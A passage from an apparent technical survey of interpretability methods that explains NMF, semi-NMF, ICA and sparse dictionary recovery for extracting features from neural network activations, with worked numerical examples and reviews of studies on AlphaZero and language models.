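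So a factor that looks meaningful at r = 36 may disappear at r = 40, and Hänni and colleagues warn that finding the network's true features with NMF may depend on knowing how many there are. The number of nonzero singular values gives only a lower bound. For example, the directions (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) span only three dimensions, because the first and third have the same sum as the second and fourth. If each appears alone in the data, there are three nonzero singular values, but NMF needs four factors for an exact fit.

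A sensible check is to run NMF with several values of r and several random starts, match the factors across runs by cosine similarity, and treat those that recur as the best candidates. NMF also requires a lot of computation for large dictionaries (large r), as Barez and colleagues point out.

### When each feature sometimes appears alone

Most of these difficulties disappear if the activations are separable, meaning that for every feature, at least one activation contains that feature and no other. Barez and colleagues list separability among the assumptions that make the decomposition unique, and credit the result to Donoho and Stodden (2003).

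A picture helps here. Since the coefficients are non-negative, every activation lies inside the cone that the features span, and the features are the cone's edges (as long as none of them is a non-negative mixture of the others). Separability puts an actual data point on each edge. The edges can then be read off from the data, and if the features are linearly independent, a simple procedure finds them:

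1. Divide each activation by the sum of its entries. Every activation is now a weighted average of the features, rescaled in the same way.
2. Pick the longest activation. An average of different points is always shorter than the longest of them, so this activation must be a pure one.
3. Remove from every activation its component along the one just picked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are r picks. The original activations at those positions are the features, up to scale.

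In the running example, step 1 takes f1 alone, f2 alone and the mixture (2.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), (0.43, 0.57) and (0.76, 0.24), with lengths 1, 0.71 and 0.80. The first pick is f1, the longest. Removing its direction leaves the other two at (0, 0.57) and (0, 0.24), so the second pick is f2. The method has no random start and can't get stuck in a local optimum. Each pick takes a couple of passes through the data, so even a matrix with hundreds of thousands of rows takes seconds.

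This procedure has a unique solution because it only accepts directions that occur in the data. The ordinary NMF objective has no such restriction, so it can return a cone that is too wide. In the example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) still rebuild all three activations perfectly, even though f2 occurs alone. This cannot happen if every feature also has a neuron to which no other feature contributes. Here f2 has such a neuron, the second, but f1 does not, so NMF can replace f2 with (0, 1).

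Separability is a strong assumption for language models. The activation for a single token presumably reflects the word, its position and its grammatical role at once, so an activation with exactly one active feature may never occur. The procedure is also sensitive to noise, because it picks the most extreme points, which may be outliers.

### AlphaZero's 36 factors

The best-known early use of NMF on a network that outplays people is in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). McGrath and colleagues mostly tested the network for concepts they had chosen in advance, such as whether a player still has both bishops, but they also used NMF to look for structure without a list of concepts.

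AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board. The blocks end in a ReLU, so the outputs are non-negative, as NMF requires. McGrath and colleagues drew 10,000 positions at random and treated each square as a separate activation, which gave a 640,000 × 256 matrix for each block. They factorised each matrix into 36 directions and a 640,000 × 36 matrix of coefficients, which reduced each square from 256 numbers to 36.

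The researchers interpreted each factor by eye, shading a chessboard with its 64 coefficients for a given position, one per square. One factor showed the diagonal moves available to a player. In the first block it covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later blocks. This fits the network's design, in which a single step of computation passes information only between neighbouring squares. A factor in the third block seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for judging exchanges. The factors can be applied to a new position by keeping the directions fixed and solving only for the coefficients.

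McGrath and colleagues computed 36 factors for each of 20 blocks, 720 in all, and could not explain most of those in the later blocks. They offered three possible reasons: the number of factors was wrong, the activations stored for a square no longer described that square, or the factors represented something too complex to understand without reference to earlier blocks. They also cautioned that even the readable factors needed quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input and check the response. The published examples therefore show that NMF can find readable directions, but not that each block of AlphaZero has 36 features.

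Researchers have used nearly the same method on other models. Hänni and colleagues mention an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where one factor responded to coins and another to characters moving right. They also mention a language model with factors for pronouns and auxiliary verbs.

### Letting directions have negative entries

Most recent language models use activation functions that can output negative numbers, and the residual stream takes both signs in any case. Plain NMF cannot handle such data without preprocessing that may distort it. Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) keeps the requirement that coefficients be non-negative but lets the directions have entries of either sign. Ding, Li and Jordan (2010) gave an algorithm that alternates between two updates:

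$$F \leftarrow A^\top C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}, \qquad C \leftarrow C \odot \sqrt{\frac{(AF)^+ + C\,(F^\top F)^-}{(AF)^- + C\,(F^\top F)^+}}$$

The first is ordinary least squares. In the second, M⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the rest to zero, while M⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The numerator and denominator are therefore non-negative, and so is C.

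The extra freedom lets more sets of directions fit the same activations. In the running example, the directions (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) rebuild f1, f2 and every non-negative mixture of them with non-negative coefficients. Plain NMF would rule out the first direction because it has a negative entry. Semi-NMF needs another constraint to pull the directions inwards, and a penalty on the size of the coefficients could provide it. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) applies semi-NMF with such a penalty to a model that handles both images and text, on the grounds that only a few concepts should be present in any one sample. With directions of length 1, the coefficients for an activation equal to f2 add up to 1 in the true dictionary and 1.4 along the neuron axes, so the penalty favours f2 as a direction.

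Non-negativity can also hide a feature entirely. If the third direction, f3 = (−0.6, 0.8), is included again, semi-NMF with two factors can rebuild every activation from f1 and f3 alone, because f2 = 1.2·f1 + f3 lies inside the cone between them. The fit would not reveal that f2 was missing, and recovering it would require a preference for shorter codes.

### Semi-NMF on language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the main test of semi-NMF against SAEs in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. They factorised the activations of neurons inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, using 100, 200, 300 or 400 factors. After each update they kept only the largest 1% of entries in each direction (5% for GPT-2 Small) and set the rest to zero. A feature in Llama is then a pattern over about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a block. This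 makes the directions sparse, on the assumption that features involve few neurons, but does not limit how many features are active at once.

Shafran and colleagues collected activations from only 200 sentences. They took 20 concepts from a public database of SAE features and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. Unless those sentences averaged more than 70 tokens, the matrix for Llama had fewer activations than neurons. They therefore created the few-feature case by choosing the inputs, and the experiment's success provides little evidence about how many features an MLP block uses on ordinary text.

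In the first of two tests, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. The score compared how closely the feature's direction aligned with the model's activations on the two sets. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF features aligned better with activations on the fitting sentences. Semi-NMF scored about as well as large public SAEs, and better than small SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. Using more factors usually raised the scores but lowered them in one middle layer of Gemma, perhaps because the number of factors, r, had exceeded the number of concepts in the data.

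The second test was steering. The model continued the words "I think that" while the researchers amplified one feature, at seven strengths and with both signs. They sampled eight continuations for each setting, 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the feature's best setting, so a feature could not score well by producing gibberish about the right topic. The comparison involved four kinds of direction:

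| Method | What it learned from | Directions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | Neuron activations on the 200 sentences | 100 |
| Small SAE | The same activations | 100 |
| Public SAE | MLP outputs, at large scale | 100 chosen at random |
| Difference in means | 72 sentences with a concept and 72 without | One for each concept |

Difference in means is the supervised baseline. It subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept, and uses the result as that concept's direction.

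Semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE at every layer tested and often matched or beat difference in means. All methods scored lower in early layers, where changing the activations tends to damage fluency. Shafran and colleagues suggest that difference in means is skewed by anything else the example sentences share, especially in early layers, whereas a factorisation can assign this unrelated material to other factors.

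Semi-NMF's lead over difference in means is the more impressive result, because difference in means is given the target concept. The lead over SAEs is harder to interpret. The small SAEs were trained on a tiny dataset, and Shafran and colleagues found them unstable: weak sparsity penalties gave features that were active too often, and strong ones gave many that were never active. The public SAEs did not have this problem, but their features were picked at random from a large dictionary that includes many obscure ones, while the semi-NMF features came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts. A fairer test would have used the SAE features that respond most to those same sentences.

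It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the non-negative coefficients. Shafran and colleagues did not test PCA or independent component analysis on the same neurons and sentences, because earlier studies had found them weaker than SAEs. The advantage might therefore come partly from working with neurons directly, or from limiting each direction to 1% of the neurons. The use of a language model as judge is a smaller concern, since its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on 50 examples.

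*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering after all, so one set of poor SAE scores may reflect how researchers selected or applied the features. Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations and note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote that survey, so it is not an independent check. The main benchmarks used at most 400 factors, whereas a typical SAE has tens of thousands of features or more. Shafran and colleagues left scaling to future work.

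### Weekdays, and the size of a feature

Shafran and colleagues also factorised the activations, then factorised the resulting directions with a smaller number of factors r, and repeated this with r shrinking each time. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences about units of time, factors for single days merged into factors for the middle and the end of the week, and then into one factor for days in general.

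The factors for the seven days shared a core of neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven day names, by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score, by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered 40 of the 42 scores for other days. PCA could not have represented these seven directions, because directions with a large shared part are far from perpendicular.

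The experiment doesn't determine how many features there are. "Monday" could be one direction that overlaps with six others, or the sum of a general weekday feature and a smaller one specific to Monday. Both descriptions fit the activations, and which one the factorisation returns depends on the choice of r.

Shafran and colleagues argue that such hierarchies belong to the network and are not a by-product of the method. In a broader test, they took the words that each fine-grained factor promoted most and measured the share that its parent also promoted. This share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated factors. However, the method itself creates some of this overlap, because the second factorisation writes each fine-grained direction as a non-negative mixture of the broader ones. A direction and its parent will therefore tend to promote some of the same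 words whether or not the network organises its concepts hierarchically.

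## Independent component analysis of activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the axes that SVD leaves undetermined. It assumes that the features' coefficients are statistically independent, so the strength of one feature carries no information about the strength of another. It doesn't require the features to be perpendicular or the coefficients to be non-negative. A typical use outside neural networks is to separate the voices of people in a room, using recordings from several microphones that each pick up a different mixture.

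ICA takes three steps:

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their mean.
2. Whiten them: express each activation in its principal components, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation.
3. Rotate the axes of the whitened space until the projections onto them are as far from Gaussian (bell-shaped) as possible.

After step 2, the activations have the same variance in every direction, so variances and covariances can't help to choose the axes. But whitening has made the problem easier, because features with uncorrelated coefficients are now perpendicular. In the running example, where PCA returned the sum and the difference of the two features, dividing by the standard deviations gives the whitened coordinates

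$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

In this space f1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and f2 along (0.71, −0.71). They are now at right angles, so step 3 can line the axes up with them by finding the right rotation, which here is 45 degrees.

### Why sparse coefficients stand out

A sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than its parts, which is the idea behind the central limit theorem. A projection that mixes several features should therefore look more Gaussian than one that contains a single feature. A common measure of the departure from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis:

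$$\mathrm{kurt}(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(y-\bar y)^2]\big)^2} - 3$$

where ȳ is the mean of y. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution.

Sparse coefficients have high excess kurtosis because they are usually zero and occasionally far from it. If a coefficient equals 1 or −1 with probability p each, and zero otherwise, its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), as Forré calculates in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026). This gives 97 for a feature that is active on 1% of inputs, 7 for one active on 10%, and zero for one active on a third. A Gaussian also has zero excess kurtosis, although a coefficient with only three possible values is not Gaussian. Kurtosis can therefore miss some features that other measures would find.

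Forré also derives what happens to kurtosis when features mix. If the coefficients are independent with variance 1, and the squares of the weights w_j add up to 1, then

$$\mathrm{kurt}\Big(\sum_j w_j c_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(c_j)$$

The fourth powers of the weights add up to 1 when only one weight is nonzero, and to less than 1 otherwise. A single feature, rather than a mixture, therefore has the largest absolute kurtosis.

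ICA recovers the features in the running example, where PCA fails. Each PCA axis gives the two features weights of ±0.71. The fourth powers of these weights are 1/4 each and sum to 1/2, so the projections onto the PCA axes have half the kurtosis of the features. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the kurtosis is 48.5 along the PCA axes and rises to 97 when the axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The projections are then c1 and c2, up to order and sign. Undoing the whitening gives the reading directions b1 and b2, and inverting the matrix that contains them gives the writing directions f1 and f2. With enough data, the cosine similarity and the MCC both approach 1.

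### The identifiability theorem

Suppose that a = Fc, where the columns of F are linearly independent and the coefficients in c are not constant and are independent of each other. Then the activations determine the features, up to order, scale and sign, if and only if at most one coefficient is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, credit this theorem to Comon (1994) for n = d and to later work for n < d. The theorem can't apply when n > d, because the columns of F are then linearly dependent.

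Two independent Gaussian coefficients with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so ICA can't identify the original axes. A single Gaussian coefficient doesn't cause this problem, because once ICA has found all the other features, only one perpendicular direction is left in the whitened space.

The other half of the theorem depends on the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent quantities are themselves independent, then every quantity with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Projections onto wrong axes that mix non-Gaussian features therefore can't be independent, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, the sum and difference of two sparse coefficients are dependent. Whenever only one of the features is active, the sum and difference have the same size, so knowing one determines the other except for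 its sign.

The theorem's conditions can be met without sparsity. For example, a layer with n = 40 features, 35 of them active at a time, can qualify if the coefficients are independent and at most one is Gaussian. But sparsity does help with noise. Forré proves that the features remain identifiable under added Gaussian noise with any covariance if no coefficient can be written as the sum of a Gaussian variable and another variable independent of it. A coefficient that is exactly zero on some fraction of inputs meets this condition, because such a sum has zero probability of being exactly zero.

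### More features than dimensions, or features that occur together

The data may determine the feature directions even when n exceeds d. Wang and Seigal report that if no coefficient is Gaussian, the directions are identifiable as long as no two are parallel. They prove that if one coefficient is Gaussian, almost any set of up to d(d − 1)/2 directions (294,528 for d = 768) is still identifiable. But when n exceeds d, no linear map can recover the coefficients, and finding the directions requires special algorithms because standard ICA returns at most d components.

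Adding f3 = (−0.6, 0.8) to the running example shows what standard ICA returns instead. If the three coefficients are independent and equally sparse, the two perpendicular axes with the greatest total kurtosis give the projections

$$0.54\,c_1 + 0.82\,c_2 + 0.18\,c_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.54\,c_1 + 0.18\,c_2 + 0.82\,c_3$$

An analyst would probably label the components f2 and f3. Both labels would be roughly right, but f1 would have no component of its own.

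In larger layers, such components can look purer than they are. In the example of 2,000 features spread evenly through 256 dimensions, with independent coefficients of equal variance, a component that points exactly at one feature has a correlation of only 0.36 with that feature's coefficient. The other features contribute 87% of the component's variance. Yet if the feature is active on one input in a thousand, those inputs score about 11 standard deviations above the average, so someone who looked only at the highest-scoring text would see one clear concept. ICA can therefore find readable directions when sparse features outnumber dimensions, but no more than 256 of the 2,000 in this example.

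Features that occur together cause a different problem, because whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated. If two features' coefficients have a correlation of ρ, the highest MCC that any uncorrelated pair of components can reach is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho} + \sqrt{1-\rho}}{2}$$

This is 0.97 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.85 for a correlation of 0.9. Features that always occur together in the same proportion merge into one component. Hierarchies are likely to cause trouble in language models, since a feature for Monday would be active only when a general weekday feature is. Two features that never occur together cause much less trouble. If each is present on 1% of inputs, their correlation is only −0.01.

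### FastICA

Kurtosis is convenient for proofs but unreliable on real data because the fourth power gives outliers too much weight. A single value of 10 among a thousand adds 10 to the average fourth power. The FastICA algorithm, which Hyvärinen introduced in 1999, usually replaces the fourth power with G(y) = log cosh y. This function grows only linearly when y is large, so the same value adds less than 0.01 to the average of G.

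FastICA looks for perpendicular unit vectors w_1, …, w_r in the whitened space that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{r}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(w_j\cdot z_i) - \mathbb{E}[G(\nu)]\Big)^2$$

where z_i is the i-th whitened activation and ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of G is 0.37 for the Gaussian. For a coefficient that is ±10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, which also has variance 1, it is 0.09. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, write the objective more briefly as maximising the average of G alone, but with sparse features this works only if G has a minus sign.

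The algorithm starts from random vectors and repeats the update

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i \tanh(w_j\cdot z_i) \;-\; w_j\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(1-\tanh^2(w_j\cdot z_i)\big)$$

After each round, the algorithm makes the vectors perpendicular and of length 1 again. It normally stops when no vector has moved by more than a small threshold, ignoring changes of sign.

### Making FastICA converge on language models

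ICA was first used in this field mainly as a baseline for SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) ran ICA on about 4 million residual-stream activations from a small model. They used fewer activations than for the SAEs because ICA converged slowly. A language model described 150 features from each method and used the descriptions to predict when the features would be active. SAE features scored far higher than ICA components in early layers, about the same in layer 4, and only slightly higher in the last layer.

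Liu and Han argue that this comparison underrated ICA because it used a standard implementation that is slow and often fails on language models. Their own version runs on GPUs and differs from the usual procedure in three ways. They fitted it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million residual-stream activations for each layer.

The first change is row normalisation, which scales every activation to length 1 before centring. This keeps the massive activations described earlier from dominating the whitening. However, it also makes independent coefficients slightly dependent, because inputs with many active features tend to have longer activations, and the scaling shrinks their coefficients more.

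The second change relaxes the stopping rule. Under the usual rule, one oscillating component makes a whole layer fail. Liu and Han also accept a layer if the 95th percentile of the components' movements is below the threshold, and they flag any components that haven't settled as unstable. The third change is that if a layer still fails, the program halves the number of components and fits again, down to a minimum of 16.

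The first two changes together raised the number of accepted layers in GPT-2 Small from 2 to 10 out of 12:

| Activations | Usual rule | With the 95th-percentile rule as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 layers | 6 layers |
| Scaled to length 1 | 8 layers | 10 layers |

The total number of iterations fell by about a fifth, from 3,492 to 2,741.

The algorithm can converge without finding features. With a thousand activations, scaled to length 1, 9 layers met the usual convergence rule, one more than with a million. But a sample that small is almost certain to produce false components. Whitened activations have an average squared length of d, so an ordinary activation has a projection of about √d onto a direction that points straight at it. That one activation adds d²/N to the kurtosis, which for GPT-2 Small is about 590 with a thousand activations and 0.6 with a million. A fit to a thousand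 activations can therefore converge on directions that only single out individual tokens.

### Labelling 150 components

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model. Annotators, described only as experts, labelled whichever side of each component, positive or negative, had the strongest example. They read high-scoring text, proposed a label, and then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. One GPT-2 component, labelled "After", scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 with "after" changed to "when". Another, labelled "Gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

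Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label, and the annotators had high confidence in 127 of those labels. A second expert tested the 127 labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert could see the original labels, so the check was not blind.

Annotators found a describable pattern in most converged components. These results don't establish that ICA components are easier to interpret than SAE features, because Liu and Han report no labelling of SAE features, PCA components or random directions under the same protocol. A component that is mostly a mixture can also have clear top examples, as the example with 2,000 features shows, and the annotators were told to check weaker examples only when the pattern was ambiguous.

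The published labels suggest that kurtosis helps identify which components to trust. Ten of the 150 had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators could not label six of these, had low confidence in three, and had high confidence in only one. Components with higher kurtosis also tend to respond to simpler patterns. Liu and Han found that these components need less of the preceding text before they respond, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. In the random sample, 98 components responded mainly to particular words, short phrases or surface forms such as an initial letter. Some of the others depended on distant context, such as one that responded when a text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

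### Probing and perturbation

The direct comparison with SAEs uses two tasks from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). Both tasks start from texts with known labels, such as biographies sorted by profession, and measure how well a few features capture each label.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept. The benchmark averages each feature's activity over the tokens of a text and picks the features whose averages differ most between texts labeled with the concept and texts without that label. It then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those features alone and measures its accuracy on new texts. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts per task.

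Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a few features affects one concept and leaves the others alone. The benchmark trains a probe for every class, finds the features that contribute most to one class, sets them to zero and measures the accuracy of all the probes again. If Δ_ij is the accuracy that the probe for class j loses when the features for class i are removed, the score is

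$$\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,\Delta_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

Suppose that removing the "dentist" features lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 20 percentage points and that of the other probes by 2 points each. The dentist class then contributes 0.18 to the score. The budget, which is the number of features removed, ranges from a handful to 500.

ICA scores can be negative but SAE features can't, so Liu and Han split each component into a positive and a negative half and treated the halves as separate features. In sparse probing, averaged over two layers of each model, ICA was competitive with large public SAEs and consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with very little training. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries, so having few features to choose from doesn't fully explain its performance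 there.

In TPP, ICA beat the public SAEs on all three models when a small or medium number of features were removed. When many were removed, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. In GPT-2 Small, a full ICA fit gives 768 components, or 1,536 halves, so removing 500 halves removes almost a third of them and is bound to affect other classes, whereas 500 features are less than 2% of an SAE with 32,000.

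Dictionary size could also explain some of ICA's lead when only a few features are removed. A large dictionary may divide a concept among many features, so removing ten of them would leave most of the concept in place. Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP scores were lower for wider public Gemma SAEs. The natural control would be a PCA basis or a small SAE with about as many features as ICA, but Liu and Han ran TPP only on ICA and the full public SAEs.

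### Doubts about the perturbation score

There are also reasons to distrust TPP itself. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated it five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. At budgets up to 50 features, the standard deviation was 16% to 39% of the average score. At budgets of 50 features or more, every SAE tested scored lower as it trained for longer.

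Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. For TPP, the rank correlation was −0.03 with a budget of 10, 0.46 with 100 and 0.60 with 500, so the score was least informative at the small budgets where ICA does best. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP to evaluate SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had already noticed that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model scored higher than those trained on the fully trained model. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

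ICA's lead appeared in three models, so random noise alone probably doesn't explain it. The more serious problem is that a higher score at small budgets may not mean better features. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and treat TPP as one diagnostic among several.

Sparse probing was more reliable in the same synthetic test. The scores of probes that used a single feature to detect a single known feature had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the SAE's directions. But probing measures only how well a method reads concepts. When Chanin shuffled the writing directions of an SAE for Gemma, its probing accuracy stayed at 0.86, while its TPP score at a budget of 10 dropped from 0.046 to 0.004. The probing results are good evidence for ICA's reading directions, but the evidence for its writing directions is weaker.

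### Overlap with SAE directions

Liu and Han tested whether ICA and SAEs find the same features by comparing each component's writing direction with every writing direction in a public SAE for the same layer and keeping the highest absolute cosine. Among the 50 labelled components of each model, the median was between 0.42 and 0.44, or an angle of about 64 degrees. The closest matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, and the weakest were 0.08 to 0.10, about what unrelated directions would produce in spaces of this size.

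The cosine between an ICA component and its matching SAE feature seems to reflect whether they respond to the same text. In the examples with a middling or high cosine, the SAE feature was also active on the text that most strongly activated the ICA component, but in those with the lowest cosine it was not. The two methods also differed on a sentence about a visit to a bank, where the leading SAE features mostly peaked at a single word and some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

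We would expect ICA components and SAE features to overlap only partly if a layer holds more features than dimensions, since ICA can return only some of the features and has to mix in the rest. The partial overlap doesn't show which method is right about any particular direction. A component with no close SAE counterpart could be a feature that the SAE missed or a blend of several that it found.

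## Recovering a small feature set from sparsity alone

ICA finds directions by assuming that the coefficients are independent. Sparsity can replace that assumption, and its guarantees are strongest when the layer has at most d features and only a few are active on any input. Under the right conditions, an efficient algorithm then recovers the features exactly.

### One active feature at a time

If k = 1, every activation is a single feature multiplied by its coefficient, so the activations lie on n rays from the origin. Dividing each activation by its length leaves only n distinct points, which are the features themselves, and any reasonable clustering algorithm will find them. (If coefficients can be negative, each feature gives two opposite points.) The features don't have to be perpendicular or even linearly independent, so n can exceed d. The data only have to include every feature at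 least once, which takes roughly n log n activations if all features are equally common, or about 150 for 40 features.

Noise makes activations that share a feature harder to cluster. In 256 dimensions, noise of 0.1 in every direction has a length of 1.6, more than a feature coefficient of 1. Two activations that share a feature with coefficient 1 then have a cosine of about 0.28 instead of 1. The cosine between unrelated activations is around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so clustering can still work. With coefficients of 0.3, the cosine for a shared feature drops to 0.03, and the clusters disappear. Projecting the activations onto the leading singular vectors first removes much of the noise. With 36 dimensions left, the cosine for a shared feature rises to 0.74 for coefficients of 1 and 0.20 for coefficients of 0.3, although the standard deviation for unrelated pairs also rises,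 to 0.17.

A second active feature does more damage. In the running example, the mixture (2.6, 0.8) lands 17 degrees from f1 after scaling, on the arc between f1 and f2. Other mixtures of f1 and f2 fill in the rest of the arc. Suppose 40 features activate independently. If each is active on 1% of inputs, 82% of the nonzero activations contain exactly one feature. The share falls to 15% when three features are active on average, and to about one in 7,500 when ten are. In the 1% and three-feature cases, the single-feature activations still form dense spots among scattered mixtures, and separability-based methods rely on these spots. When ten features are active on average, there are almost no single-feature activations to cluster.

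Using more clusters doesn't solve the problem, because the extra clusters represent mixtures. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that ordinary dictionary learning behaves the same way as the dictionary becomes very wide, refining its categories until each ray of data has its own concept.

We can also look for planes and higher-dimensional subspaces instead of rays, since activations with the same k active features lie in the same k-dimensional subspace. But 40 features taken three at a time give 9,880 subspaces. An older uniqueness argument requires k + 1 activations in each subspace, which is about 40,000 activations in total for k = 3 and more than nine billion for k = 10. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) avoids this growth by following one feature across all inputs instead of grouping inputs by which features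 they contain.

### The sparsest readings

List a feature's coefficients on all N activations, and call the list p_j the profile of feature j. A sparse feature has a profile that is mostly zeros. Now choose any direction w and take its dot product with every activation:

$$(w\cdot a_1,\; \dots,\; w\cdot a_N) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (w\cdot f_j)\, p_j$$

The resulting list of readings is a mixture of the profiles. If the features are linearly independent, every mixture of profiles comes from some w, including each profile on its own. The set of all such lists is the row space of the matrix whose columns are the activations. A mixture of two profiles usually has more nonzero entries than either profile, because the two features are mostly active on different inputs. The sparsest lists should therefore be the profiles themselves, up to scale.

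Suppose that f1 and f2 in the running example are each active on 10% of inputs, independently, with varying strengths. Reading along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to f2, gives 0.8·c1, so the reading is nonzero only on the 10% of inputs where f1 is active. Reading along (0, 1) gives 0.8·c2, which is also nonzero on 10% of inputs. Every other direction in the plane picks up both features and gives a nonzero reading on 19% of inputs. Along f1 itself, for example, the reading is c1 + 0.6·c2.

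So the search returns (0.8, −0.6) for the first feature, which is 37 degrees away from f1. It is the reading direction b1 scaled to length 1. As *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) puts it in matrix terms, a successful search yields a scaled row of the inverse dictionary. The writing directions come afterwards, by inverting the matrix that has the reading directions as its rows:

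$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are (1.25, 0) and (0.75, 1), which are f1 and f2 once scaled to length 1.

### A linear program for each feature

Counting nonzero readings makes for a very hard optimisation problem, because the count jumps as w changes. Spielman and colleagues replaced the count with the sum of absolute values, a common substitute that favours zeros. They also had to rule out the useless answer w = 0, which they did by fixing the reading on some chosen vector r:

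$$\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{N} |w\cdot a_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot r = 1$$

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably, with no risk of stopping at a local optimum.

The choice of r determines which feature the program recovers. Suppose three of seven activations equal f1, three equal f2 and one is the mixture 2f1 + f2 = (2.6, 0.8), which we use as r. The vector (0.5, −0.375), which is proportional to b1, gives a reading of 0.5 on each copy of f1, zero on each copy of f2 and 1 on the mixture, for a total of 2.5. The vector (0, 1.25), which reads f2, gives a total of 4, and a multiple of f1 itself gives about 2.85. The minimum is 2.5, so the program returns the reading direction for f1, the feature with the larger coefficient in r. With r = f2, it returns the reading direction for f2.

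The sum of absolute values is an imperfect substitute for the number of nonzero readings, though. If the mixture occurred twice, the program with r = f2 would return (−0.5, 1.625). This direction gives zero on both mixtures but mixes the two features everywhere else. Its absolute readings sum to 4.5, compared with 5 for the correct direction, even though more of them are nonzero.

The full algorithm, called ER-SpUD, works as follows:

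1. Pair up the activations at random, and let r be the sum of each pair in turn.
2. Solve the linear program for each r, and store the list of readings it gives.
3. Go through the lists from the sparsest upwards, keeping each one that is not a mixture of those already kept, until there are n.
4. Treat these lists as the profiles, and solve for the writing directions by least squares.

Step 1 uses sums of pairs because the program needs one coefficient in r to be clearly larger than the rest. If every active coefficient is 1 or −1, all the active coefficients in a single activation are the same size. But when two activations share exactly one active feature, with the same sign, their sum has a coefficient of ±2 for that feature and ±1 for the other active features. An earlier method by Gottlieb and Neylon used single neurons for r instead. Spielman and colleagues point out that it fails on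 some dictionaries with perpendicular features, because every feature contributes equally strongly to every neuron, so no coefficient in r is larger than the rest.

### What the theorem requires

The guarantee for ER-SpUD assumes that the dictionary is square (n = d) and invertible. The dictionary can otherwise be arbitrary, so its features may overlap strongly. If n is below d, an analyst can first use SVD to reduce the activations to the n dimensions they span. The guarantee also assumes that the data contain no noise and that each coefficient is nonzero with probability θ, independently of the others. The nonzero values must also be independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and rarely very large.

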